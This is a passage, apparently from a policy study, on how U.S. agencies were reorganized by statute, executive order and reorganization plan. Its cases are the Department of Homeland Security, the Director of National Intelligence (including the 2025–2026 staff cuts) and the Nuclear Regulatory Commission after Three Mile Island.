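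According to the Congressional Research Service's history of the legislation, *Homeland Security* (2003), the House's standing committees then had about three weeks to suggest changes to Bush's bill, and several tried to protect agencies they oversaw. The transportation committee wanted to keep the Coast Guard and FEMA out of the new department, and to leave the TSA where it was until it was fully organized. The judiciary committee wanted the Secret Service to go to the Justice Department. The special committee that wrote the final House version, led by Majority Leader Dick Armey, did not have to follow these recommendations and kept most of Bush's design. The House passed the bill by 295 votes to 132, 32 days after its introduction.

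The bill would probably have taken much longer without that special committee. A reorganization that affects several departments falls under several congressional committees, and each chairman can slow it down. House leaders from both parties had agreed in advance to a procedure that took most of this power away from the chairmen.

### The fight over personnel rules

The Senate began debate on 3 September and spent much of the next month on the rights of the department's employees. Bush wanted to let the new secretary and the government's personnel office jointly write a separate system for pay, hiring and performance. Lieberman's version kept existing civil service protections and collective bargaining rights. The administration argued that a department fighting terrorism needed flexibility in managing its workforce. Critics worried about political influence over hiring and about unequal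 pay for similar jobs.

Few senators still opposed the department itself. On 24 September the Senate rejected, by 70 votes to 28, Byrd's plan to decide on its contents in stages. But ending debate on a bill takes 60 votes, and neither side had 60 for its position on personnel. A fourth attempt to end debate on Lieberman's version failed on 26 September, and an attempt on a Republican version close to Bush's failed on 1 October. Senator Ben Nelson offered a compromise, but Bush had already said he would accept nothing less than the Republican version. Congress went home for the midterm elections without passing a bill.

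Republicans won control of the Senate in November, but the deadlock ended before the new majority took over. On 13 November the House passed a compromise bill that gave Bush most of the personnel powers he had asked for, and the Senate set Lieberman's version aside by 50 votes to 47. Two days later 65 senators voted to end debate, and on 19 November the Senate passed the bill by 90 votes to 9. Most of these senators had also been part of the deadlock in October. Democrats had just been through an election while opposing a popular president on security, and if they had kept blocking the bill, they would have faced a Republican majority in January with less chance of winning concessions.

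Bush asked for a department only after 268 of the 440 days had passed. The House voted about seven weeks after his announcement, and the Senate took another 116 days. Congress was slow compared with a president signing an order, but the White House caused the longest single delay.

### Twenty-two agencies and a slow opening

The act brought together all or part of 22 agencies, including Customs from the Treasury, the Coast Guard and the TSA from Transportation, and FEMA, which had been independent. The Congressional Research Service puts the workforce at some 170,000, while academic accounts give nearly a quarter of a million. The lower figure is the better estimate of how many people the act moved because it comes from the planning in 2002. The higher one probably includes later growth, since the TSA was still hiring screeners then.

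Congress left much of the timing to the president. Section 1502 of the act required him to submit a reorganization plan within 60 days, covering the transfer of agencies and any consolidation among them. The plan, which govinfo reproduces alongside the statute, is dated 25 November 2002, the same day as the act, and Bush modified it on 30 January 2003. He could put it into effect without a vote of Congress. This authority was a one-time version of the old reorganization power, limited to agencies that Congress had already agreed to move.

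Ridge became the first secretary when the act took effect on 24 January 2003. The office required Senate confirmation and gave him legal authority over the agencies he had spent a year trying to persuade. Most of them joined the department on 1 March, 536 days after the attacks. Counting from each disaster, Salazar's order was signed more than a year sooner than the act, but Interior's two offshore bureaus opened only a week sooner than the department. The two openings are not quite equivalent, because Interior had already divided its staff and regulations, while Homeland Security still had most of its integration to do.

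The White House office shrank almost immediately. The new department took over managing incidents, reviewing budgets and deciding on threat alerts, which left the office with little to do beyond maintaining the national strategy that Ridge had published in July 2002. By mid-2003 the administration had renamed the office's budget account and was apparently moving 66 staff to the Homeland Security Council, a cabinet-level advisory group that the act had put into statute. House appropriators asked what work remained that the department could not do, and cut the council's request from $8.3 million to $4.1 million. The executive order that created the office, which Bush had signed less than two years earlier, was still in force.

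### Did the merger serve security?

Supporters of the department argued that dozens of agencies shared the work and nobody below the president could make them cooperate. Bush said his plan would consolidate existing programs under better management without expanding the government. Ridge's experience made the supporters' argument more convincing, because he was a capable and well-connected coordinator and had still just spent months losing disputes with cabinet departments.

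But that argument does not explain why the department had to be so large. Lieberman's bill, as his committee first approved it, would have moved about 119,500 employees and roughly a third as many major components as Bush's. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, complained in July 2002 that Bush's plan put too many different activities in one department. The libertarian Cato Institute objected that the plan added bureaucracy but left out the CIA and the FBI, although early evidence pointed to poor coordination among intelligence agencies as the main failure before the attacks. Only two FBI units moved to the department, and one of them had 15 employees. Congress took up the intelligence agencies separately in 2004.

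*Crisis bureaucracy* (2006), by Dara Kay Cohen, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Barry Weingast, offers a political explanation for the department's size. It argues that Bush reversed himself partly to avoid losing a major vote but, more importantly, used the merger to advance domestic goals that had little to do with terrorism. The agencies he moved had older duties, or "legacy mandates," such as preventing oil spills and protecting fisheries. An agency given new security work but no new money has to take people and equipment away from other work. A president who wanted less environmental regulation could get it this way without asking Congress to repeal any environmental law.

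Cohen and her co-authors support this with evidence about what the administration knew and proposed. Some of its aides had identified security risks in a large merger, yet it pressed for the largest department it could get. Legislators and agency employees also saw at the time that the merger threatened the agencies' older duties. The White House promised that the reorganization would not cost more, even as it considered including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Cohen and her colleagues find these choices hard to explain unless the White House wanted to affect the older work, but they concede that they cannot establish how far Bush and his advisers consciously planned it.

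The Coast Guard is their best example. Cuéllar (2007) reported in *Running Aground* that Coast Guard boats and aircraft spent 64 percent fewer hours on environmental protection than before the attacks, 43 percent fewer on enforcing marine safety, and a third fewer on protecting fish and other marine life. The Coast Guard's annual spending on environmental protection fell from over $250 million in 2001 to under $150 million in 2005.

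The merger can't explain all of these large declines. The Coast Guard was already reporting the lost hours while it was moving into Homeland Security. It had started escorting ships and guarding ports soon after the attacks, when it was still part of the Department of Transportation, and any president would probably have given it that work. The spending figures fit the theory better because they cover Homeland Security's first years, though they too are measured from 2001.

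Cuéllar also cites the department's own estimate that the share of its resources spent on work outside homeland security fell from 40 percent in 2003 to 10 percent in 2006, while its overall budget stayed nearly flat. If the work itself changed that much, this is strong evidence for the theory. But such a steep drop in three years might partly reflect relabeling, since the act never defined homeland security and officials had an obvious incentive to classify things like patrol boats as security programs when requesting money.

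The record in Congress also complicates the claim about motive. In July 2002, when Democrats controlled the Senate, Lieberman's committee approved a revised bill that covered largely the same agencies as the House bill. Democrats were hardly trying to weaken environmental regulation. Some may have wanted the department to look as ambitious as Bush's, and Congress was in a hurry. Members made little effort to separate the agencies' security work from their other duties, partly because splitting agencies would have meant paying for duplicate administration. The theory is more persuasive about how the merger affected older duties than about why Bush wanted it.

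Congress gave the Coast Guard some protection. Section 888 of the act requires the department to keep it as a distinct entity and restricts transfers of its functions and equipment. The Center for a New American Security, a defense research group, notes that the service entered the department without giving up any assets or responsibilities, and that its 11 missions now appear in statute (CNAS, 2022). Six of them, including search and rescue and marine environmental protection, are outside homeland security. A secretary cannot abolish those missions, but the statute does not set how many patrol hours each receives, so a secretary could reduce those hours without Congress repealing anything.

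### What the secretary can still rearrange

The department has lasted, and the clause that established it is still in the U.S. Code, under *Executive department; mission*. Its internal structure has been much less stable, because section 872 of the act, as passed by Congress, gave the secretary a power to reorganize it.

Under that section, titled "Reorganization" in the U.S. Code, the secretary may reassign functions among officers and may create, combine or close units after giving congressional committees 60 days' notice and an explanation. Congress does not have to approve the changes. The secretary may not use this power to abolish a unit, program or function that a statute requires. But the Congressional Research Service notes that, for most changes short of abolition, the section does not expressly protect arrangements that Congress made by statute. A secretary might therefore move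 much of a statutory unit's work elsewhere without abolishing the unit.

Secretaries used section 872 nine times. The largest use followed a review in 2005, less than three years after the department opened. Some of the secretary's plans went beyond what he could do alone, and the Congressional Research Service (2005) advised that parts of the reorganization might need legislation because of the section's limits.

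Congress then began taking the power back. After Hurricane Katrina it exempted FEMA from section 872. A 2007 spending act barred the department from using money to carry out the section, and Congress has repeated the ban almost every year since. It omitted the ban in fiscal 2017 and made an exception in fiscal 2022 so that the department could set up an Office of Health Security. Section 872 remains in the Code, but in most years the department has needed explicit permission from Congress to use it.

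That helps explain why a fairly modest change took an act of Congress. On 16 November 2018, President Donald Trump signed a law turning the department's existing directorate for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, such as power grids, into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Because the spending ban was back in force, the secretary probably could not have made this change by order, and a later secretary cannot undo it by order either.

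Congress used the same law to reassign the remaining parts of the old directorate. It moved the biometric identity office to the department's management branch. It gave the secretary 90 days, after the Government Accountability Office completed a review, to decide where in the department to put the Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings. If no place in the department was suitable, the secretary had to explain why to Congress and recommend one elsewhere in the government.

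## The Director of National Intelligence and the 2004 intelligence statute

The Homeland Security Act left the CIA, the Pentagon's intelligence agencies and nearly all of the FBI where they were, and Congress did not reorganize them for another two years. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress had set up to investigate the attacks, published its report on 22 July 2004. Thirty-six days later, President Bush signed four executive orders in response. On 17 December he signed a statute creating a Director of National Intelligence, 148 days after the report but 1,193 days after the attacks.

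### One official with three jobs

Under the National Security Act of 1947, a Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA, advised the president on intelligence and was supposed to coordinate the other intelligence agencies, but he had little power to do so. The Defense Department controlled roughly 80 percent of intelligence spending and housed the largest agencies, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds spy satellites.

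In December 1998 George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, told senior colleagues in a memo that the country was at war with Osama bin Laden and that he wanted no people or resources spared. The 9/11 Commission found that the memo had little effect on the CIA or the other agencies. It also found that by March 2000 CIA officers had information that one al-Qaeda operative held a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put the two men on a watchlist until late August 2001, and both were among the hijackers.

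The commission wanted a National Intelligence Director in the Executive Office of the President, with control over the agencies' budgets and a say in who ran them. It also proposed a National Counterterrorism Center to combine intelligence analysis with the planning of joint operations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 9/11 Commission and a National Counterterrorism Center*, the center's head would need Senate confirmation and report to the new director.

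Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, objected within weeks that the commission's history of the attacks did not support its plan for reorganization. His objection fits the watchlist failure fairly well, since officers can forget to pass on a name no matter who controls the budget. It fits Tenet's memo less well, because Tenet, as head of the intelligence agencies, had picked the right priority but could not make the other agencies act on it.

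### Why nothing passed in 2002 or 2003

Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill to create a single intelligence chief in June 2002. The House and Senate intelligence committees recommended creating such a position that December, at the end of their own inquiry into the September 11 attacks. Neither chamber voted on the idea.

Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, opposed any loss of control over agencies that supported troops in the field. The armed services committees in Congress, which oversee the Pentagon, had their own reasons to agree with him, and Bush did not overrule him. Congress spent much of 2002 on the Homeland Security Act, and late that year it strengthened Rumsfeld's position by giving him a new under secretary for intelligence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, which made it a bad time to propose taking satellites away from the military.

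The commission's report made the old arrangement politically harder to defend, as did the failure to find the weapons that the agencies had reported in Iraq. The commission's five Republicans and five Democrats were unanimous, and they published the report during a presidential campaign, while relatives of the victims lobbied for its recommendations. John Kerry, Bush's opponent, quickly endorsed all the recommendations. On 2 August Bush called for a national intelligence director without full control of the budget, and in September he accepted stronger budget powers for the position.

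### What Bush could do by order

On 27 August 2004, Bush signed two orders that changed the management of intelligence, along with others on information sharing and civil liberties. In its *Fact Sheet* (2004), the White House claimed that these orders "strain the limits of his authority". It presented the new powers as interim ones, for the Director of Central Intelligence to use until Congress created a national intelligence director.

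Bush established the National Counterterrorism Center in *Executive Order 13354* (2004). He made it the government's main office for analyzing intelligence on terrorism, except for purely domestic information. It could also plan operations across departments and assign tasks to lead agencies, but under the order it "shall not direct the execution of operations". An agency that objected to its assignment could appeal to the National Security Council. Bush could act quickly partly because he built on the Terrorist Threat Integration Center, a smaller joint office that had opened in 2003.

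The second order, *Executive Order 13355* (2004) in the Code of Federal Regulations, dealt with the director's power over other agencies. It directed him to "develop, determine, and present" a combined intelligence budget and to set priorities for collecting intelligence. Department heads who appointed the chief of an intelligence agency now needed the director's agreement to their choice.

The Director of Central Intelligence could move money between agencies only "consistent with applicable law", and under the law at the time a department head could block a transfer by objecting. Bush could not remove that veto by executive order. He also could not separate the job of coordinating the agencies from the job of running the CIA, because Congress had given both to the same official in 1947.

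### The bargain with the Pentagon's allies

Senators Susan Collins and Joseph Lieberman wrote a bill that closely followed the commission's recommendations, and the Senate passed it by 96 votes to 2 on 6 October. House leaders had introduced a broader bill in September that also covered border security and the prosecution of terrorists (House Judiciary Committee, *9/11 Recommendations Implementation Act*, 2004). The House passed it by 282 votes to 134 on 8 October.

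Negotiations then stalled over the Pentagon's role in intelligence. Duncan Hunter, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, argued that soldiers in combat depended on satellites and intercepts, and that commanders should not have to go through an official outside their chain of command to get them. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Hunter in support of continuing to route intelligence funds through the Secretary of Defense. Another House committee chairman, James Sensenbrenner, wanted tougher rules on immigration and driver's licenses. On 20 November, Speaker Dennis Hastert declined to bring an agreed bill to a vote because Hunter and Sensenbrenner opposed it, although it would probably have passed with Democratic support.

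Hunter's concern was reasonable, since a general in Iraq and an analyst in Washington can both need the same satellite, and someone has to decide whose request comes first. But his committee also stood to lose influence over the spending if control moved to a new official.

Hunter dropped his opposition on 6 December in return for a clause protecting the departments. Senate and House negotiators filed a final text the next day. The House approved it by 336 votes to 75 that evening, and the Senate by 89 to 2 on 8 December. Both sides had a reason to settle because the bill would have died when that Congress ended in January.

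| | Orders of August 2004 | Act of December 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Who coordinates the agencies | The Director of Central Intelligence, who also runs the CIA | A separate director, confirmed by the Senate, who may not also run the CIA |
| Who prepares the combined budget | The same official, with advice from department heads | The new director, using proposals from the agencies and departments |
| Who controls the release of money | No change | The White House budget office, at the new director's "exclusive direction", through the departments |
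| Moving money between agencies | Only as earlier law allowed | No departmental veto below $150 million and 5 percent of a department's intelligence funds in a year |
| Moving staff | Agencies lend staff to the counterterrorism center on request, where the law allows | Up to 100 people to a new center in its first year; other moves last two years at most |
| Who chooses the head of the counterterrorism center | The Director of Central Intelligence, with the president's approval | The president, with the Senate's consent |

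The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* gave the new director financial powers that no executive order could have supplied. If a department's finance officer ignores the director's instructions on spending, the director must report it to Congress within 15 days of finding out.

The director can still move only small sums without the department head's consent. The $150 million limit was about a third of one percent of the National Intelligence Program, which pays for most of the national agencies and cost $43.5 billion in fiscal 2007. The limit applies to each department or agency separately, but the Pentagon had most of the money.

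#### Section 1018

Hunter's clause, section 1018, requires the president to issue guidelines for carrying out the director's powers "in a manner that respects and does not abrogate" the statutory responsibilities of department heads. It was still in force as of the act's December 2025 amendments.

Much of the clause in section 1018 came from Bush's own orders. Executive Orders 13354 and 13355 both had sections on respecting the authority of department heads, and both cited almost the same list of laws as section 1018. The list includes 5 U.S.C. 301, the general provision on running a department, and the law that puts the Secretary of Defense in charge of the Defense Department.

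Section 1018's promise not to abrogate the statutory responsibilities of department heads would change very little in an executive order, because a president cannot override a statute by order. It has more effect in an act of Congress. When two statutes conflict, courts often let the newer one prevail, so the director could have argued that the new powers displaced some of the Secretary of Defense's older ones. Section 1018 made that argument much harder to win. The act also does not define "abrogate", so a department that wanted to resist the director could claim that almost any unwelcome instruction abrogated its statutory responsibilities.

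John Negroponte, the first director, took office on 21 April 2005, 125 days after Bush signed the act.

### Executive Order 13470 and the limits of repair by order

Bush tried to settle some of these arguments on 30 July 2008 with Executive Order 13470, which rewrote the standing order on intelligence and revoked Executive Orders 13354 and 13355. Agencies now had to carry out the director's instructions by default. A department head who thought an instruction violated section 1018 could take the matter to the director, the National Security Council or the president, but could not ignore it. The order also gave the director a larger role in removing agency heads. If the director and a department head disagreed about a removal, either could take a recommendation to the president.

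This was probably as far as an order could go. Bush decided who must object and to whom, which the act had left open, but he had to repeat the promise not to abrogate the departments' responsibilities. Personal relations at the time also helped. Robert Gates, who had replaced Rumsfeld, was a former CIA director and had already let his under secretary for intelligence also serve on the staff of the Director of National Intelligence.

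A dispute the next year showed how much the director's authority still depended on the president. Dennis Blair, Barack Obama's first director, issued a directive claiming the right to choose his own representatives in foreign capitals. The CIA's station chiefs had always filled that role, and Leon Panetta, the CIA director, told his staff to disregard the directive. The White House sided with Panetta, even though he was legally Blair's subordinate and Blair had the support of a statute and a presidential order.

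### What the design achieved

In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart counted 340 recommendations for improving intelligence that commissions and study groups had made in the decade before the attacks, and found that the government had fully carried out only 35. She blamed organizations' resistance to change, politicians' incentives and the division of power among agencies and committees. The 2004 act fits her account. Congress passed it only after the attacks, a unanimous commission report and an election, and the Pentagon still kept its largest intelligence agencies.

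In *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006), law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell questioned whether merging control was the right aim, arguing that unified agencies and overlapping ones each have drawbacks. Overlap wastes money and lets agencies leave work to one another, but it also gives the government a second chance to catch a mistake. If two offices each miss one warning in five and their errors are independent, both will miss the same warning only one time in 25. If one director gives them the same sources and assumptions, both may miss it nearly one time in five.

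Congress seems to have recognized some of this danger, because the act requires regular competitive analysis and a process for "red-team" reviews, in which analysts challenge an agency's conclusions. O'Connell also discussed unifying congressional oversight, which the commission had recommended along with unifying the agencies. Congress was much less willing to reorganize its own committees than to reorganize the agencies.

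Thomas Fingar, the first deputy director for analysis, defended the reform in *Reducing Uncertainty* (2011) by comparing two estimates from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons was badly wrong. He argued that by the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program, the council was checking its sources more carefully and stating its uncertainty more clearly. Fingar was defending his own work, and two estimates are a small sample. But he described improvements in everyday methods, which a coordinator can change without overcoming opposition from the Pentagon.

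The counterterrorism center has a mixed record too. On 25 December 2009 a Nigerian man, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit. His father had already warned the US embassy in Nigeria about him, and the government had other clues. The Senate Intelligence Committee later counted 14 points of failure, including some at the center. Better sharing had given the center's analysts access to more information, but they still failed to connect it. That supports Posner's objection, although a single case can't show how many plots the center helped to stop.

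### Shrinking the office in 2025 and 2026

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had about 2,000 employees when Donald Trump began his second term. By July 2026 it had little more than half that many, according to congressional aides quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Trump and many Republicans in Congress said the office had grown far beyond what lawmakers intended.

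Tulsi Gabbard, Trump's first director in that term, began the cuts. In August 2025 she announced a plan called ODNI 2.0, which MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* describes as a reduction of nearly 50 percent by the end of September. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* reports a smaller planned cut, from 2,000 people to about 1,300. Her plan also had other parts of the office take over the core work of three centers, which dealt with foreign influence on American politics, weapons proliferation and biosecurity, and cyber threats.

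Gabbard left in June 2026, and Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in national security, the acting director. The act requires a nominee to have "extensive national security expertise", but Trump never nominated Pulte. The act also makes the principal deputy director the acting director during a vacancy, though a general law on vacancies arguably lets a president choose someone else.

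Within days of arriving, Pulte had fired six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, accepted that there was room for some reductions but told Pulte that an acting director should not make large structural changes, especially without consulting Congress. Pulte kept cutting staff. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, reported that he announced a fifth and "near final" round of dismissals on 28 July. If the 30 percent reduction was measured from a staff of about 1,300, roughly 900 people were left.

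Officials said that the counterterrorism center had lost few people in the cuts, but the National Intelligence Council lost about 20, including senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe. Congress had written both bodies into statute, so their legal status does not explain the difference, but politics probably does. Trump has long distrusted the analysts who assessed Russian interference in the 2016 election, and few politicians want to be blamed for weakening the center that Congress created after September 11. If Fingar was right about where the reform worked best, the cuts fell on one of its most successful parts.

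#### What needed Congress

Gabbard and Pulte needed no new law for most of this. The act lists offices that must exist but hardly mentions their size. Its statement that the office should have "appropriate levels of personnel resources" is only the "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force. Members of the National Intelligence Council serve at the director's pleasure. The director must give the council whatever staff "may be necessary", and in practice decides how many that is.

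Of the three centers, Congress had provided for the influence and proliferation centers by statute, while Obama first set up the cyber center by memorandum in 2015. Only Congress could repeal a section of the U.S. Code, but Gabbard could transfer staff and work from any of the centers. This let her shrink them without asking Congress for a vote she might have lost. Moving the counterterrorism center to another agency would be harder because its own section of the U.S. Code, *National Counterterrorism Center* (2004), puts it inside the director's office.

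Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, has reversed some of these changes just as easily. In July the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Clayton, a federal prosecutor who now also leads the government's AI task force. At his hearing he had declined to promise to restore the three centers. But Palmer (2026), in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed*, relayed a *New York Times* report that Clayton wanted to return the office to "traditional" work such as coordinating the 18 agencies. He disbanded a team that Gabbard had set up to declassify old files, and he halted several of Pulte's projects.

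By November he was also trying to undo some of the staff cuts, according to an NBC News report summarized in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). The effort had so far focused on people the office had sent back to their home agencies, according to a passage of the report quoted in Lynch's *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (2026). They are probably the easiest to recover, since most should still be working for agencies that Clayton oversees.

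Clayton can ask them back because no statute sets a lower limit on his staff. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed a legal cap of 650 full-time employees. If Congress adopted it, Clayton would have to cut the office further, and no later director could exceed the cap until Congress changed the law again.

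## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission after Three Mile Island

In 1980, Jimmy Carter reorganized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, by sending Congress a plan that would take effect unless one house voted against it. George W. Bush did not have this option in 2002 and 2004.

On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve and a series of operator errors drained cooling water from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident was the worst in the history of American nuclear power.

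### Kemeny's single administrator

Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate the accident, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979 its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* proposed abolishing the five-member NRC and creating a new agency under a single administrator. The administrator would need Senate confirmation and serve a long term that did not match the president's, but the president could dismiss him at any time. The commission still called this an "independent agency", meaning that it would be outside the cabinet departments, though not independent of the president.

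Congress established the NRC in 1974 when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Minerals Management Service later had a similar conflict. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, the 1974 act called the NRC an "independent regulatory commission", and Congress gave it several members so that its decisions would draw on a range of expertise and stay free of industry influence. Under the act, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

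The Kemeny Commission thought that five commissioners with equal authority could not run a safety agency. One member said in Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* that a collegial body delays decisions while it searches for "the lowest common denominator of agreement". City Journal quotes another member, Governor Bruce Babbitt of Arizona, calling the NRC "a headless agency". The Kemeny Commission also found that top managers worked in Washington while most of the staff worked in the Maryland suburbs, and that years of critical studies had produced very few significant improvements.

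Other investigators agreed that the NRC was poorly managed. Carter's message to Congress, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2010), cites a study the NRC had paid for, which described office directors running "independent fiefdoms". To fix this, the NRC might have needed only to put one of its five members in charge of the staff, rather than replace the commission with a single head. GAO's *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980*, a summary of testimony to Congress, calls the NRC's first five years complacent and supports a stronger chair. But it argues for keeping the commission, because a group would decide nuclear policy better than one person.

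Carter sided with the auditors. The law also made that choice easier. A reorganization plan could not abolish an independent regulatory agency, so Kemeny's main proposal would have needed an ordinary statute.

### The December 1979 directive

Carter announced his response on 7 December 1979, 254 days after the accident. He said he fully agreed with the "letter and the spirit and the intent" of Kemeny's recommendations, although he left out the largest one (Carter, 1979, *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*). He promised a reorganization plan to strengthen the NRC chair, and he gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), then less than a year old, the lead in emergency planning outside the plants. FEMA was to review the emergency plans of every state with an operating reactor by June 1980.

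Carter could make the transfer to FEMA without Congress. In the spring of 1979, GAO had recommended that FEMA take the lead and noted that it could do so through administrative action. Carter could have acted months earlier, but he waited for Kemeny's report.

Carter could move this work easily because it consisted mainly of helping state and local governments plan and included no power over the companies that ran reactors. The Kemeny Commission had also wanted FEMA to approve a state's emergency plan before any new plant there could get an operating license. Carter could not impose that condition by directive, because Congress had given licensing to the NRC. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness of State and Local Governments* describes the task that followed as dividing the review and approval of these plans between the NRC and FEMA.

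FEMA set up a Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program to handle its share of the work, and the program continued after FEMA joined the Department of Homeland Security in 2003. Carter had moved this work from the NRC to FEMA, and a later president could have moved it back just as easily, but few officials had a reason to want that.

### What the plan gave the chair

| Date | Days since the accident | Step |
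|---|---|---|
| 7 December 1979 | 254 | Carter gives FEMA the lead outside the plants |
| 18 March 1980 | 356 | Carter sets up a nuclear safety oversight committee by executive order |
| 27 March 1980 | 365 | Carter sends Congress the reorganization plan |
| 5 May 1980 | 404 | Carter amends the plan |
| 30 May 1980 | 429 | The House rejects a resolution to block it |
| 12 June 1980 | 442 | The plan meets the last legal requirement |
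| 1 October 1980 | 553 | Effective date, unless Carter chose an earlier one |

The White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) left the five commissioners in charge of policy, rules, and formal orders and rulings in individual cases. They could settle doubts about whether a matter was theirs by majority vote. Nearly everything else went to the chair, who had previously been one of five equals. The chair became the NRC's spokesman and chief executive, prepared its budget, controlled spending within the programs the commissioners approved, and proposed people for most top jobs.

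The plan also put the chair in charge of emergencies. Carter told Congress that the five commissioners could not act quickly together or give the public one clear account, and that existing law stopped them from delegating their emergency authority to one member. Under section 3 of the plan, the chair can declare an emergency at a particular plant, issue orders and advise local officials without a vote. The chair must follow the commission's general policies, keep the other members informed as far as conditions allow, and report to them afterwards. The plan let one person use powers the commissioners already held jointly, and it created no new coercive powers.

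Congress could block a plan but not rewrite it, so any changes had to come from Carter. After congressional hearings he sent amendments, most of which limited the chair's power. Carter (1980) gave the other commissioners a vote on four additional senior appointments, including the executive director who runs the staff. He required the chair to leave daily administration to that director and to keep the commissioners "fully and currently informed". But he also put the chair in charge of planning new policy, which he thought the NRC had neglected because nobody was clearly responsible for it.

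Congress allowed the plan to take effect 77 days after Carter submitted it. That was 442 days after the accident, because Carter spent the first year investigating it and preparing the plan. The Homeland Security Act took two days less, counting from the September 11 attacks. The reorganization procedure therefore saved time only after Carter had decided what to propose. Even that comparison favors the procedure, because Carter was rearranging one agency, while Bush was combining parts of 22.

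The plan also left out money Carter wanted to help citizens' groups pay to take part in licensing hearings. He told Congress that a reorganization plan could not authorize this funding and that he had asked for an appropriation instead.

Most of the commissioners opposed the plan. As the NRC's chairman, Ahearne had to present their view to Congress in *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, although he disagreed with it. The majority argued that the plan would make the NRC's structure worse, fail to make plants safer, and cause "friction and distrust".

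The predicted friction eventually came in 2011, when all four of the other commissioners, two from each party, complained to the White House about Chairman Gregory Jaczko. They could complain openly about the president's choice of chairman partly because the president could not easily fire them. Critics objected, among other things, that Jaczko had used emergency powers after the Fukushima accident in Japan, although section 3 covers plants that the NRC licenses or regulates. The Republican-led House Oversight Committee (2011) concluded that "Congress never intended that commercial nuclear power be regulated by a single individual." Jaczko resigned in 2012.

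### Chadha and the ratification of 1984

The *Chadha* ruling of June 1983, which struck down the legislative veto, exposed Carter's plan to a legal challenge. If Congress would not have granted the reorganization power without that veto, the whole 1977 act might be invalid, along with anything a president had done under it.

Employers soon made this argument against the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Carter had used a 1978 plan to move enforcement of the age discrimination and equal pay laws from the Labor Department to the EEOC. In OpenJurist's *Muller Optical Company v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*, a company resisted an age discrimination investigation by claiming that the transfer was void. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *EEOC v. State of Del. Dept. of H. & Ss* (1984) sets out the EEOC's replies that courts could cut the veto from the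 act and keep the rest, and that Congress had in any case accepted the transfer, for example by funding the work.

Some district judges agreed with both replies. But in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. CBS Inc* (OpenJurist), a federal appeals court in New York reversed one of them in 1984 and held that the EEOC lacked the authority. The NRC's plan rested on the same 1977 act, so a reactor operator could have used the same argument against an order that the chair issued alone in an emergency.

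Congress ended the doubt about past reorganization plans on 19 October 1984, 484 days after *Chadha*. *Public Law 98-532* (1984) "ratifies and affirms as law" every plan that presidents had already put into effect. Its second section, reprinted in the U.S. Code, treats earlier actions under those plans as if an act of Congress had expressly approved the reorganization. Congress did not have to debate whether each plan was wise. Even a member who disliked the NRC's stronger chair would have had little reason to put more than forty years of reorganizations at risk.

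The ratification gave Carter's plan the same legal standing as a statute, so a later president cannot revoke it by order. The NRC regulation reproduced by FindLaw (2025) still cites the plan as a source of the chair's powers. The procedure that produced the plan expired that December.

### Executive Order 14300

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, titled *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 May 2025, citing his authority under the Constitution and the laws in general. He told the NRC to change itself and did not try to change its statutes or Carter's plan.

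According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the NRC had 18 months, until late November 2026, to overhaul its regulations. The new rules were to give it no more than 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a reactor. The State of Oklahoma's summary of the order, *Executive Order 14300*, also lists a one-year limit for deciding whether an existing reactor may keep running, staff cuts, and a faster route for small reactors.

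Like Trump, Congress wanted quicker decisions, and it had already passed the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which told the NRC to work more efficiently. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues find in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the recent reforms are making the NRC more efficient. They also warn that further changes could damage its independence and public confidence in it, both of which they consider essential to the industry's past growth. If they are right, reactor companies themselves have reason to want a regulator that is able to turn them down.

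A president who gives orders to an independent commission depends on its members to carry them out. Late on 13 June 2025, three weeks after signing the order, Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, a Democrat whose term ran until 2029, in an e-mail that gave no reason. Hanson was the first commissioner to be fired since the NRC opened in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction".

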